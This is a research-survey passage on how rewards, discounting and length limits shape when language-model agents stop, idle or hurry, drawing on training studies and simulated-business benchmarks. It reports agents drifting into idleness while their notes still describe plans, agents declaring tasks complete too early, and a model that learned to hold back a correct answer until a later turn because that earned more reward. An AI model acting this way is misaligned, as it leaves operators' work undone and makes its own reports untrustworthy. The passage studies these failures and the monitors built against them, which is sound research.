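A graded penalty starts to apply before the limit. Yang and colleagues' survey describes one in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that reduces the reward in proportion to how far a response runs past a threshold. If the penalty rises from 0 at 12,000 tokens to 1 at 16,000, another 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. A model that is unlikely to solve the problem should therefore stop at 12,000 tokens. Before that point, it has no more incentive to finish sooner than with γ = 1 alone.

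Excluding runs that hit the limit from the update keeps sound reasoning from being penalized just for being long. But it also means that a model that would otherwise answer wrongly does better to keep going until the limit, because a wrong answer lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it and an unfinished run does not. If a model solves half its tasks and runs out of time on the rest, the remaining data contain only successes.

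A fixed penalty has the opposite effect. In the table, even the wrong answers score above average, so training makes them more likely. The model learns to answer in time, whether or not the answer is right.

*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies such a penalty to runs that it deliberately stops early. It measures how far each sampled token falls short of the one the model rated most likely. When the smoothed gap is large compared with a second network's estimate of future reward, the program stops the run, treats it as a failure and gives it −1. The target is to stop about a quarter of runs this way. A separate limit of 8,192 tokens remains in place.

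A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 45.3 with ordinary PPO, and its training used 22 per cent fewer tokens. When the program stopped runs at random points at the same rate, the score fell to 42.4, which suggests that marking runs as failures at arbitrary points hurts performance. The detector also made mistakes. On average, 2.7 per cent of runs would have reached a correct answer if it had let them continue. The incentive to answer before the detector fires didn't visibly shorten answers. When Li and colleagues let some stopped runs continue, the length of those runs stayed close to that under PPO.

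Tests that check the environment can instead grade whatever state the agent has reached. Ma and colleagues describe their reward this way, both for runs that declare completion and for runs that reach the turn limit. An agent that finishes the work at turn 5 and then idles until turn 50 still earns a reward of 1. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to declare completion as long as another turn might help and can do no damage. If it still stops too early, the cause must be something other than the reward, for instance the demonstrations it learned from or too little training.

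None of these treatments helps if the task can't be done within the limit. When all eight attempts run out of time, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Its behaviour on longer tasks then depends on how it generalises from shorter ones. Ma and colleagues get some information from groups with no successful attempt by running the task's checks after every turn. With a 4-billion-parameter model, 55 per cent of these groups contained attempts that had made different amounts of progress.

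### Discounting by the turn

Ma and colleagues also ran the clearest test of discounting in language-model agents. Their method rewards each turn with half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and adds 1 at the end if the task is complete. Each turn's credit depends partly on the return from that turn onwards. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1, three times each, and kept everything else the same.

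| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 1 | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

The two smaller models' runs were 9 and 20 per cent shorter than with GRPO when γ was 0.95, and about as long as with GRPO when γ was 1. Discounting therefore made these agents hasty, as it did the agent that took the short cut with the backup tape.

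Ma and colleagues call the effect a "length tax". The 5 per cent reduction for each extra turn is the same whether the agent was idle or made a useful check that the reward doesn't register.

The method strengthens this effect by subtracting the average return of all turns in all attempts at the task from each turn's return. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 turns and another in 30. Ignoring the rewards for progress, the average return at γ = 0.95 is 0.59, while the first turn of the longer attempt has a return of only 0.23. The first 19 turns of that attempt fall below the average, so this part of the credit makes them less likely even though they led to success. At γ = 1, every turn in both attempts has a return of 1, so none is discouraged.

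The recorded training runs show the same preference for shorter attempts. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92 to 94 per cent of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same runs with γ = 1, the share fell to 5 to 16 per cent.

They attribute the lost accuracy to missing steps, since the losses were largest on tasks that need many turns. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the results by difficulty were:

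| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The model also lost nearly seven points on easy tasks, so missing steps may not be the whole explanation. Discounting weakens the credit for early turns, which could make learning less effective. In another version, Ma and colleagues discounted only in groups where every attempt succeeded and the attempts differed in little but speed. The 9-billion-parameter model then completed 73.6 per cent of tasks, so these groups account for a little under half of its loss.

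The same pressure helps when extra turns are useless. *GEM* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Lower values of γ reduced the number of turns to near the optimum of about 5.6, which requires halving the range with each guess. According to the paper, γ below 1 is incompatible with GRPO, and earlier projects using GRPO adjusted the turn limit instead to make agents efficient.

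A third comparison is harder to interpret. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with code in at most three turns. Average accuracy was 45.4 per cent at γ = 0.5, 45.1 at 0.7, 46.9 at 0.9 and 46.2 at 1.0, and they conclude that 0.9 is best. But the scores for γ = 1.0 are identical to those of a version that also lacked their extra reward for partly correct code, so the γ = 1.0 model seems to have been trained without either discounting or that reward. Without the extra reward, discounting lowered the average from 46.2 to 45.3. Three turns also leave little room for delay, since at γ = 0.9 a success on the last turn is still weighted at 0.81 on the first.

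One reward formula uses the symbol γ for something other than an ordinary discount factor. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), a model writes a program and then gets one chance to correct it. The reward is (r₂ − r₁) + γr₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second versions. At γ = 0, two correct programs earn 0, while a wrong program followed by a correct one earns 1. Training often made the first attempt worse, so the model delayed the correct answer until the second turn, where it earned more. At γ = 1, only the second version counts, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. Any γ below 1 creates an incentive to hold back, because the formula rewards improvement by subtracting (1 − γ)r₁ from the second score, whereas ordinary discounting would favour the early answer.

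Designers can also discount by the token, which requires a γ much closer to 1. If a turn has 500 tokens, a γ of 0.95 per turn corresponds to about 0.9999 per token. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, found that discounting reasoning tokens shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports worse performance when γ for the correctness reward was too low. It suggests that only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward, so training undervalued the earlier steps. A token 5,000 places before the end receives less than 1 per cent of the final reward at γ = 0.999, compared with 61 per cent at γ = 0.9999.

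### Why a long failure can be cheap

An algorithm can favour long, unsuccessful runs even with γ = 1 and no special treatment of the limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such bias to the original GRPO algorithm, which averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.001 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 when it has 10,000, so training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, training favours the short ones, because they gain the most per token.

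The model can come to write short correct answers and long wrong ones. An observer might mistake the long answers for procrastination, or for persistence on hard problems. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's definition doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same fixed length and the division does no harm.

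The per-token argument is incomplete. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum, so the total doesn't shrink in proportion to length. Its different derivation still reaches the same conclusion about which answers grow and which shrink. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in any single GRPO step, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and that it is stronger in a related algorithm called GSPO. The drift in length then depends on accuracy, with answers getting shorter if the model is mostly right and longer if it is mostly wrong.

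Experiments support the predicted direction. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two simpler training methods and finds that the model writes longer outputs when it learns from both correct and wrong answers than when it learns only from correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained with the per-answer average wrote much longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. Part of such a gap could appear under any algorithm, because harder problems tend to need more reasoning and lead to more errors.

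DAPO avoids the bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in a failed answer counts equally. Ma et al. and Ding et al. both use this version, so the per-answer average can't explain the effects of γ in their experiments.

### Demonstrations cut short

Language models also learn to act by imitation, and here too a limit on length can determine what they learn about finishing a task. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. It learned by imitating about 59,400 completed runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers cut these runs off after 4K, 8K, 12K or 16K tokens (1K is 1,024) and trained one version of the model on each set.

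This training involves no reward, so nothing is discounted. It uses every demonstrated token before the cut and none after it. The study therefore measures an effect of truncation alone. It resembles the auditor example, in which the agent's training episodes all ended before the audit.

Dang and colleagues tested each version eight times on every task in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench.

| Demonstrations cut at | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved only once or twice | Training time (hours) |
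|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 24 | 15 | 10.2 |
| 8K | 97 | 25 | 11 | 21.7 |
| 12K | 111 | 29 | 12 | 35.4 |
| 16K | 110 | 26 | 9 | 50.8 |

Results improved up to 12K and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks, with 44, 55, 65 and 64 successes on one and 96, 118, 139 and 137 on the other. Although the total stayed level between 12K and 16K, results on individual tasks changed a lot. Eleven tasks gained a combined 18 successes, and thirteen lost a combined 19.

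The next table gives successes out of eight on individual tasks, which suggest what changed. Dang and colleagues caution that differences of one or two may be due to chance.

| Task | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack the password of an archive | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Modernise the build of a Fortran program | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Write a simple web scraper | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Complete a task in the text editor Vim | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

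On the password task, the 12K model averaged 27 steps and the 16K model averaged 33. Models trained on shorter demonstrations never solved it. Every success on the Fortran build task is a recovery from an error, because the build has to fail before the model can repair it. On this task, the 16K model succeeded most often and averaged 12.9 steps, compared with 15.5 for the 8K model.

On the web scraper, the 4K model never recovered after encountering the bug. In some runs it treated the bad output as acceptable, and in others it edited the final report but left the corrupted data file unchanged. Dang and colleagues describe this as a habit of stopping after a failure, whereas longer-trained models diagnose the problem and retry. The 16K model did recover, once after 22 steps. But in several of its failed runs, it already had a working script, found a small formatting problem, and either kept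 correcting it or introduced an error that broke the script.

The drawback of continuing is clearest on the Vim task. The 8K model solved it in five of eight runs, averaging 13 steps per run, while the 16K model solved it in three, averaging 23. Across all tasks, successful runs took an average of 10.8 steps with the 12K model and 12.7 with the 16K model. However, the 4K model didn't always stop early. Its runs on the Vim task averaged 28 steps, the most of any version. The evidence that it stopped prematurely comes mainly from how it handled errors, and Dang and colleagues don't report how long failed runs lasted overall. A later cut also gives the model more text to learn from, so part of the improvement up to 12K may come from more training.

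To explain the levelling off, they bound how much worse the trained model imitates complete runs than the best available policy does. If H is the number of demonstrated decisions before the cut and N the number of demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − f

excess loss ≤ B(H) + √2·Γ·M·√((C(H) + log(2/f))/N).

The first term, B(H), is the bias from the cut. Many policies can match the demonstrations equally well up to decision H and differ afterwards, and B(H) is the excess loss of the worst of them over a complete run. It is zero when nothing is cut. The second term is the estimation error from having finitely many examples. C(H) measures how many different policies the learner must distinguish using the demonstrations, and it can only grow as they include later and more varied situations. M is the largest possible loss on one decision, and Γ bounds how much a small error before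 the cut can grow over the complete run.

A later cut raises the second term and, by assumption, lowers the first, so the best cut may lie somewhere in between. With more demonstrations, the second term shrinks and the best cut tends to move later. The bound concerns how well the model imitates and doesn't predict task success or run length. Dang and colleagues state that the bound doesn't explain the needless continuation, which they treat as an empirical finding.

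Based on the bound, Dang and colleagues tried a different way to use long demonstrations. They first trained a model on everything up to 8K, then measured the probability it assigned to the rest of each longer demonstration, and continued training on the most probable ones. When they used the most probable 75 per cent and cut demonstrations at 16K, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts rose from 9 to 14. With the most probable half, the model still had 122 successes, and total training time was 23 per cent lower than for ordinary training at 16K.

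Most of this gain came from training in two stages. At 16K, the second stage raised successes to 123 without any selection and to 122 with a random 75 per cent. Both figures are within or close to the reported variation of the 126. The two-stage models also made two more passes over the long demonstrations, which could account for some of the improvement. Selection made a clearer difference at 12K, where the most probable quarter gave 125 successes, a random quarter 116 and the least probable quarter 108.

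Refinement shortened some runs. On a task to build a small server that computes Fibonacci numbers, training on the best half at 16K raised successes from four to seven and cut the average run from 14 steps to 8. On the Vim task, it lowered the success rate, and the same model failed all eight attempts.

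## Idleness and early stopping in long runs of language-model agents

In the training runs described so far, language-model agents took at most a few dozen turns. Researchers have also had such agents manage simulated businesses for many simulated months, which takes hundreds or thousands of tool calls. In many of these runs, the agent does less and less or gives up long before the end. No study has traced this to reward, discounting or a time limit in training.

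### Four ways to leave work undone

Suppose the database agent is a language model, and the operator wants backups to keep finishing. The operator might call any of the following behaviours "procrastination", but they break different requirements.

| What the agent does | Requirement it breaks | When a log proves the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, while its notes still plan the next backup | GFp, "backups keep finishing" | Only at a deadline or the end of the run |
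| Declares the job done when it isn't | "Never declare the job done before it is done", a safety requirement | At the declaration |
| Repeats a command that keeps failing | Fp, "eventually a backup finishes" | Only at a deadline or the end of the run |
| Promises a backup later and never makes it | G(p → Fq), where p is the promise and q the backup | At the promised time, if the promise names one |

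If declaring completion ends the episode, an agent that does so before finishing the task also fails the requirement to finish it eventually. It is hard to tell an agent that is stuck in a loop from one that is persisting, because both are constantly active in their logs. The simulations below all have a last day or a message limit, so one can tell from the finished log whether the agent did what it had to do.

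### Idle drift in a coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A language model runs each firm for 90 days and tries to earn as much net income as it can. The model under test runs one of the roasters, which buys green beans, roasts them and sells them on. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the other five firms.

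Each simulated day allows up to 20 actions. An agent with nothing more to do calls the tool wait_for_next_day, though a message or an offer can bring it back the same day. A day counts as idle if the agent calls only this tool. For comparison, one simple program waits every day and another follows fixed rules for stock and prices. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Who runs the roaster | Net income | Idle days out of 90 |
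|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $3,109 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $2,782 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2,236 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,695 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | $1,597 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $454 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −$630 | 40 |
| Fixed rules | −$1,931 | 0 |
| Always waits | −$2,765 | 90 |

The program that always waits loses little more than the daily operating cost of $30. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than that on average, because it traded at first. In its three runs, long inactivity began on days 26, 66 and 25 and lasted until the end. Sugiura and colleagues call this idle drift, in which the agent repeatedly chooses to wait while its written assessments and plans stay coherent. These stretches average 51 days, but there were only 40 idle days per run, so the agent must have made a call other than waiting on at least a fifth of those 51 days.

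On day 26 of one run, the agent had just received 29 kg of ordinary roasted coffee and 8 kg of a more expensive kind. Although its cash had fallen from $15,000 to $13,225, it described the business as "operating at peak efficiency" and planned to spend the remaining 64 days carrying out its strategy. Then it called the waiting tool. It answered no messages and made no trades for the rest of the simulation.

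At the average prices Haiku obtained, the new stock was worth about $560. The agent had already paid to produce it, so selling would have been a gain even if it discounted future income steeply. The agent's notes mentioned a spring festival on days 40 to 53, when consumer demand triples, and holding the stock until then might have made sense. But the agent kept waiting through the festival too.

The log resembles that of Lamont and colleagues' agent, which kept planning to start at the next step. Those researchers chose their agent's discount function, but nobody knows whether anything in Haiku's training has a similar effect. Sugiura and colleagues call the causes unclear. They suggest that a long history may shift the model's behaviour, or that the model may choose overcautious actions, possibly to save tokens. The notes from day 26 do include a count of the tokens the agent had used, about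 103,000 of 200,000.

The researchers had also disabled or minimised the models' reasoning to save time and money. A later version of the benchmark, with newer models and somewhat different rules, shows how much reasoning can matter by comparing each model at its highest and lowest effort settings, again over 90 days. The action counts exclude waiting.

| Model | Actions, highest effort | Actions, lowest effort | Net income, highest effort | Net income, lowest effort |
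|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 856 | 282 | $15,925 | $3,705 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,071 | 586 | $14,369 | $4,538 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,211 | 392 | $5,577 | $453 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 772 | 209 | $5,040 | −$543 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 968 | 621 | $3,559 | $5,559 |
| GLM-5.3 | 633 | 433 | $2,644 | $2,381 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 953 | 423 | $2,471 | $2,119 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 766 | 1,106 | −$210 | $4,164 |

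Seven of the eight models acted less at the lowest effort setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 went from nearly nine actions a day to about two, and from a profit to a loss. Only the setting changed, so lower effort reduces activity in most of these models. But it is unclear from the totals whether an agent did a little every day or stopped partway, so they don't reproduce idle drift. Kimi K3.1 Pro earned more with fewer actions, so less activity did not always reduce earnings.

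### A vending machine and a false belief

An earlier benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), already had a tool for waiting until the next day. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It orders stock by email, has the machine refilled, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Each model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 82 per cent of the simulated days, o3-mini for 80 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 44 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku for 13 per cent. A person who did the task for five hours was still selling at the end, after 67 simulated days. The logs of o3-mini include long periods in which it only waited, without restocking or writing to suppliers.

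Backlund and Petersson also report that all models used their tools much less after about day 120. Part of this decline comes from the limit of 2,000 messages per run. Runs that averaged more than about 17 messages a day reached the limit before day 120, so the averages for later days include only agents that had been less active.

In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent gave up because of false beliefs. It assumed that an order had arrived before it had, so it couldn't restock the machine. It also thought that a run fails after ten days without sales, but the rule is ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, and at message 245 of 1,076 it announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The software reminded the agent to continue whenever it called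 no tool, but the agent had stopped operating the machine.

In its announcement, the agent declared the task complete too early, but the episode continued. From then on, the run looked much like idleness, and the fee kept accumulating. The earlier messages are the only evidence that the agent had stopped because it thought the business was over.

### A year or more in business

Newer models show similar declines over longer periods. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them an online store to run for 365 simulated days. Twice a day, the agent got a window in which it could look for products, list them, change prices and check orders, or do nothing. Shi and colleagues measured steadiness as the share of windows with at least one tool call during each agent's least active 30-day period.

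Three people without experience in online selling scored 100 per cent. With ReAct, the simpler of the two programs the researchers used to run the models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 per cent and the other seven models scored between 11 and 53 per cent. Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68 per cent of its windows in the first quarter of the year and in 23 per cent in the last quarter.

An idle window isn't always a mistake, because products already listed keep selling. Qwen3.7-Max earned more with the other program, Hermes, than any other combination of model and program did, although it acted in only 22 per cent of windows in its least active month. A rule-based program that checked the store every day scored 100 per cent for steadiness but ended with less than half as much money. Still, the three people were steadier than the best model and ended with more than three times its assets.

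Three individual runs say more about causes:

- Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store couldn't recover, although useful actions were still possible. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows.
- Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty places in the store. New listings take 14 days to reach full exposure, so this would have been reasonable with three days left, but 83 remained. The agent corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed.
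- Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. It cut the store from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In the simulation, each product has its own demand, so the removals brought no benefit.

The second agent was acting sensibly given the wrong date it was working from, and the third was following a policy, though all three stores looked neglected to an outside observer.

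In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a software company for an even longer period, 500 days. The company starts with $1 million, and only the cash on the last day counts. The paper describes each model's best run. Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled on cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash, and ended with about $71,000. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became more passive once it had built up a reserve. Its customer numbers fell to zero partway through, and it ended with $2.4 million. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plans into the final weeks and ended with $12.6 million.

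Winding a business down can be the right plan when the run really does end. GPT-5.6 Sol also let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and ended with $11.3 million. Money spent on new customers just before day 500 has no time to earn a return, just as the hopper with a clock gained nothing by landing safely after its final leap. To classify inactivity as a failure, an observer has to estimate what the agent could still have earned by acting.

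### Software that keeps an agent working

The simplest remedy is to remove the option of stopping. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025 with PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Most models often finished early, reporting either that they were done or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. A second version of the software removed the option to finish early and told the agent to work step by step. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent and that of o3-mini from 2.6 to 8.5 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0 to 16.1 per cent. Because the instructions changed too, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing that option.

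The later version of CoffeeBench also ignores any declaration of completion before the last day, so the agent cannot end the run early by this route, but it can still call the waiting tool 90 times.

Task lists and saved notes are meant to help an agent remember what it has left to do. In MerchantBench, Hermes provides both, along with code execution and reusable written procedures. Average final assets across the eight models were 53 per cent higher with Hermes than with ReAct. Steadiness changed little, averaging 43 per cent with ReAct and 39 per cent with Hermes. Five models were steadier with Hermes and three were less steady, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With Hermes, agents therefore made better use of their active periods but went idle about as much.

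The surrounding software can also make an agent less active. For most of their tests, Chen and colleagues used a minimal program that gives the model a terminal and a file for notes. They then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two programming products. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and performed worse. Since the models hadn't changed, the software must have caused the difference. They suspect the products' built-in instructions, which suit software engineering, but couldn't inspect everything the products do.

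Another approach is to combine routine chores in a script, so that one decision covers several of them. In the later CoffeeBench runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote a script that accepts offers above a minimum price, pays invoices that are due and lists unsold stock, all in one call. The agent still has to run the script.

### Runs that should end early

An agent that never gives up also spends money on tasks it won't complete. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to monitor runs of programming tasks and recognise those that were failing. The training data were finished runs and the results of their final tests. The monitor checks a new run at step 5 and every third step after that, estimating the probability of failure from the last three actions and their results. If the estimate is above a threshold, it ends the run. They set the threshold so that, on a separate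 set of runs, the monitor would stop at most 5 per cent of those that would have succeeded.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the monitor stopped an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna in only 6 of 119 failing runs and 3 of 306 that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task fell by 4.5 per cent. On the more expensive SWE-bench Pro, it stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, or 28 per cent, far above the target. The cost per solved task still fell by 24 per cent, because total spending dropped by about 45 per cent, but this may not benefit a user who needs the 40 lost solutions.

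An accurate monitor can still cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the monitors tested at predicting failures in runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It caught 32 per cent of the failing runs and kept 96 per cent of the successful ones, but its checks raised the cost per solved task by 35 per cent. The number of steps taken barely helped to predict failure among runs that had cost about the same so far.

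Unlike *ESPO*, which stops runs during training, StopLoss leaves the agent unchanged, so the agent doesn't learn to rush an answer before the monitor intervenes.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts eventual failure from the first round of interaction by applying simple linear classifiers to the model's internal activations rather than its output. A series of these checks, set to keep 90 per cent of the successful runs, saved between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much computing as the best single check.

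### Weighing the explanations

Small errors that grow are the best-supported explanation for some individual runs. In the cases of the closed vending business, the misdated end of the year and the shrinking store, each log contains a false belief that makes the agent's later behaviour understandable. Haiku's notes from day 26 assess its coffee business too favourably, but that doesn't explain a failure to sell coffee, which even a healthy business has to do. Accumulated error also can't explain what Ruan and colleagues detect in the first round, before errors have had time to build up. Their classifiers may be detecting tasks that are too hard for the model.

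The evidence on lost context is mixed. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between breakdowns and when the model's 30,000-token window filled up, which they take as a sign that memory limits weren't responsible. This is evidence against the first overflow as a trigger, but an agent could still go wrong much later, when a particular delivery date drops out of the window.

Agents can become passive without a very long history. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did so in CEO-Bench, where the software clears the record of past actions every simulated week and keeps only the instructions and the agent's own notes. Their notes could have kept them passive, though, because an agent that reads "protect cash" at the start of each week may keep following that policy after the reason for it has gone.

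Unclear instructions can't fully explain idle drift in CoffeeBench. Its instructions give the length of the simulation and the scoring method, and six of the seven models given them averaged four idle days or fewer. Instructions may still matter for a model that already tends to stop, as the results with Claude Code and Codex suggest.

Short training runs are a plausible cause of idleness, since Dang and colleagues showed that cutting demonstrations short changes how a model handles later difficulties. Haiku became inactive only after weeks of simulated trading. But the studies of simulated businesses tested finished models and could not vary their training. Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, and still no model finished with more cash than it started with. Models can therefore do poorly without a long run, although a low cash balance isn't evidence of idleness.

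Discounting is the explanation with the weakest support, because most language-model training uses γ = 1. But an agent trained with a lower γ could behave this way if its work cost money now and brought in cash later. If the agent takes ten turns a day and customers pay after 30 days, the payment is 300 turns away. At γ = 0.95 per turn, that payment counts for almost nothing, so the agent would never buy stock.

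### How to test for a cause in training

Some explanations can be tested without retraining. A researcher could restore the coffee market to its state on Haiku's day 26 and continue from there many times, changing one thing in each version. One version would replace the long history with a short neutral summary, another would hide the token count, and a third would turn reasoning on. If the agent starts trading again in only one version, the researcher has found something that sustains the inactivity. Sugiura and colleagues have published their code and full logs, so a first attempt is feasible.

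To connect idleness to reward or discounting, researchers would have to train copies of the same open-weight model in such a market, varying only γ, the length of training episodes, or how the training code treats an episode that reaches its limit. Each copy would then run a business for longer than any of them had in training. To exclude sensible waiting, researchers should count a day as idle only if a profitable action was available, such as selling roasted coffee to a retailer with an open offer.

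If discounting is the cause, copies with a lower γ should be idle more often, and the difference should shrink when customers pay immediately. If the episode limit is the cause, a copy trained on 30-day episodes should become idle earlier than one trained on 90-day episodes, even with γ = 1. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, discounting made agents hurry. An experiment with a business whose costs come before its income would test whether discounting can also make a language-model agent wait.

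## How language-model agents keep time, wait and meet deadlines

In the simulated businesses, time mostly advanced when the agent called a tool, so the agent could in principle count the days. In other settings, time passes while the agent writes, and an operator is more likely to ask for a backup "by midnight on Friday" than "within 300 turns". An agent that misjudges the time may miss the deadline or abandon a wait too early, which can look just like procrastination or haste in the log.

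### Telling the time from text

A language model's input is text, sometimes with images, and it doesn't change as the seconds pass. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model has learned from training data how long tasks take people, and the surrounding software can give it the current time. But it can't observe its own speed or how long it has been writing. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a cheaper chip.

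An agent can't work out how much time has passed just by counting the tokens it writes, even if its writing speed is known, because it also waits for tools. In the runs analysed in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools took 54 to 73 per cent of the total time, depending on the model.

Agents can find the time in other ways. Many commands print how long they took, log files contain timestamps, and most agents can run a command that shows the clock. Transcript length is a rougher guide to elapsed time. In early tests reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), the number of visible events correlated strongly with running time in Claude Code (r = 0.91) and less strongly in Codex (r = 0.52).

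An agent can't use the length of its transcript to tell how much time has passed while nothing happened. If the operator asks about the backup on Monday and again on Thursday, the transcript grows by one message. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on such gaps in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. In each conversation, the agent had already looked something up before the user asked a last question after a short, medium or long pause. People judged whether the agent should check again or answer from what it had.

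The best model scored just over 55 per cent without timestamps, where guessing would score 50, and no model scored above 65 with them. Timestamps made most models check more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and training on the human judgements helped much more.

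### Estimating their own running time

Garikaparthi asked four models how long each of 68 short tasks would take them, then timed the models on those tasks. The headline result, that forecasts were four to seven times too long, applies only to the two OpenAI models, whose median ratios of forecast to actual time were 3.6 for GPT-4o and 6.1 for GPT-5. The two smaller open-weight models tended to guess too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

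In another test, four models chose which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task labelled as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of these (18 per cent), which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. This evidence is weak, because the other three models scored close to chance, and if all four had been guessing, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least one would do this badly.

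On six longer tasks that involved several steps and tools, forecasts of the time needed were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that tasks that had run for 10 minutes had taken 30 seconds.

Newer coding agents are better at forecasting how long their runs will take, at least on longer work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

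Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual time. In an earlier test where every task was to rebuild a program from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted around an hour and a half, almost regardless of the program. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. The later improvement may partly reflect the greater variety of tasks, since it is easier to tell an exam question from a research project than to tell one program from another.

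After finishing a task, an agent can use time cues in its transcript to estimate how long the task took. With these cues, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7 per cent. When the researchers removed timestamps and other cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' errors reached a factor of about 2.6. This version also left out the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing cues may not explain the whole difference. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. On the remaining tasks, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

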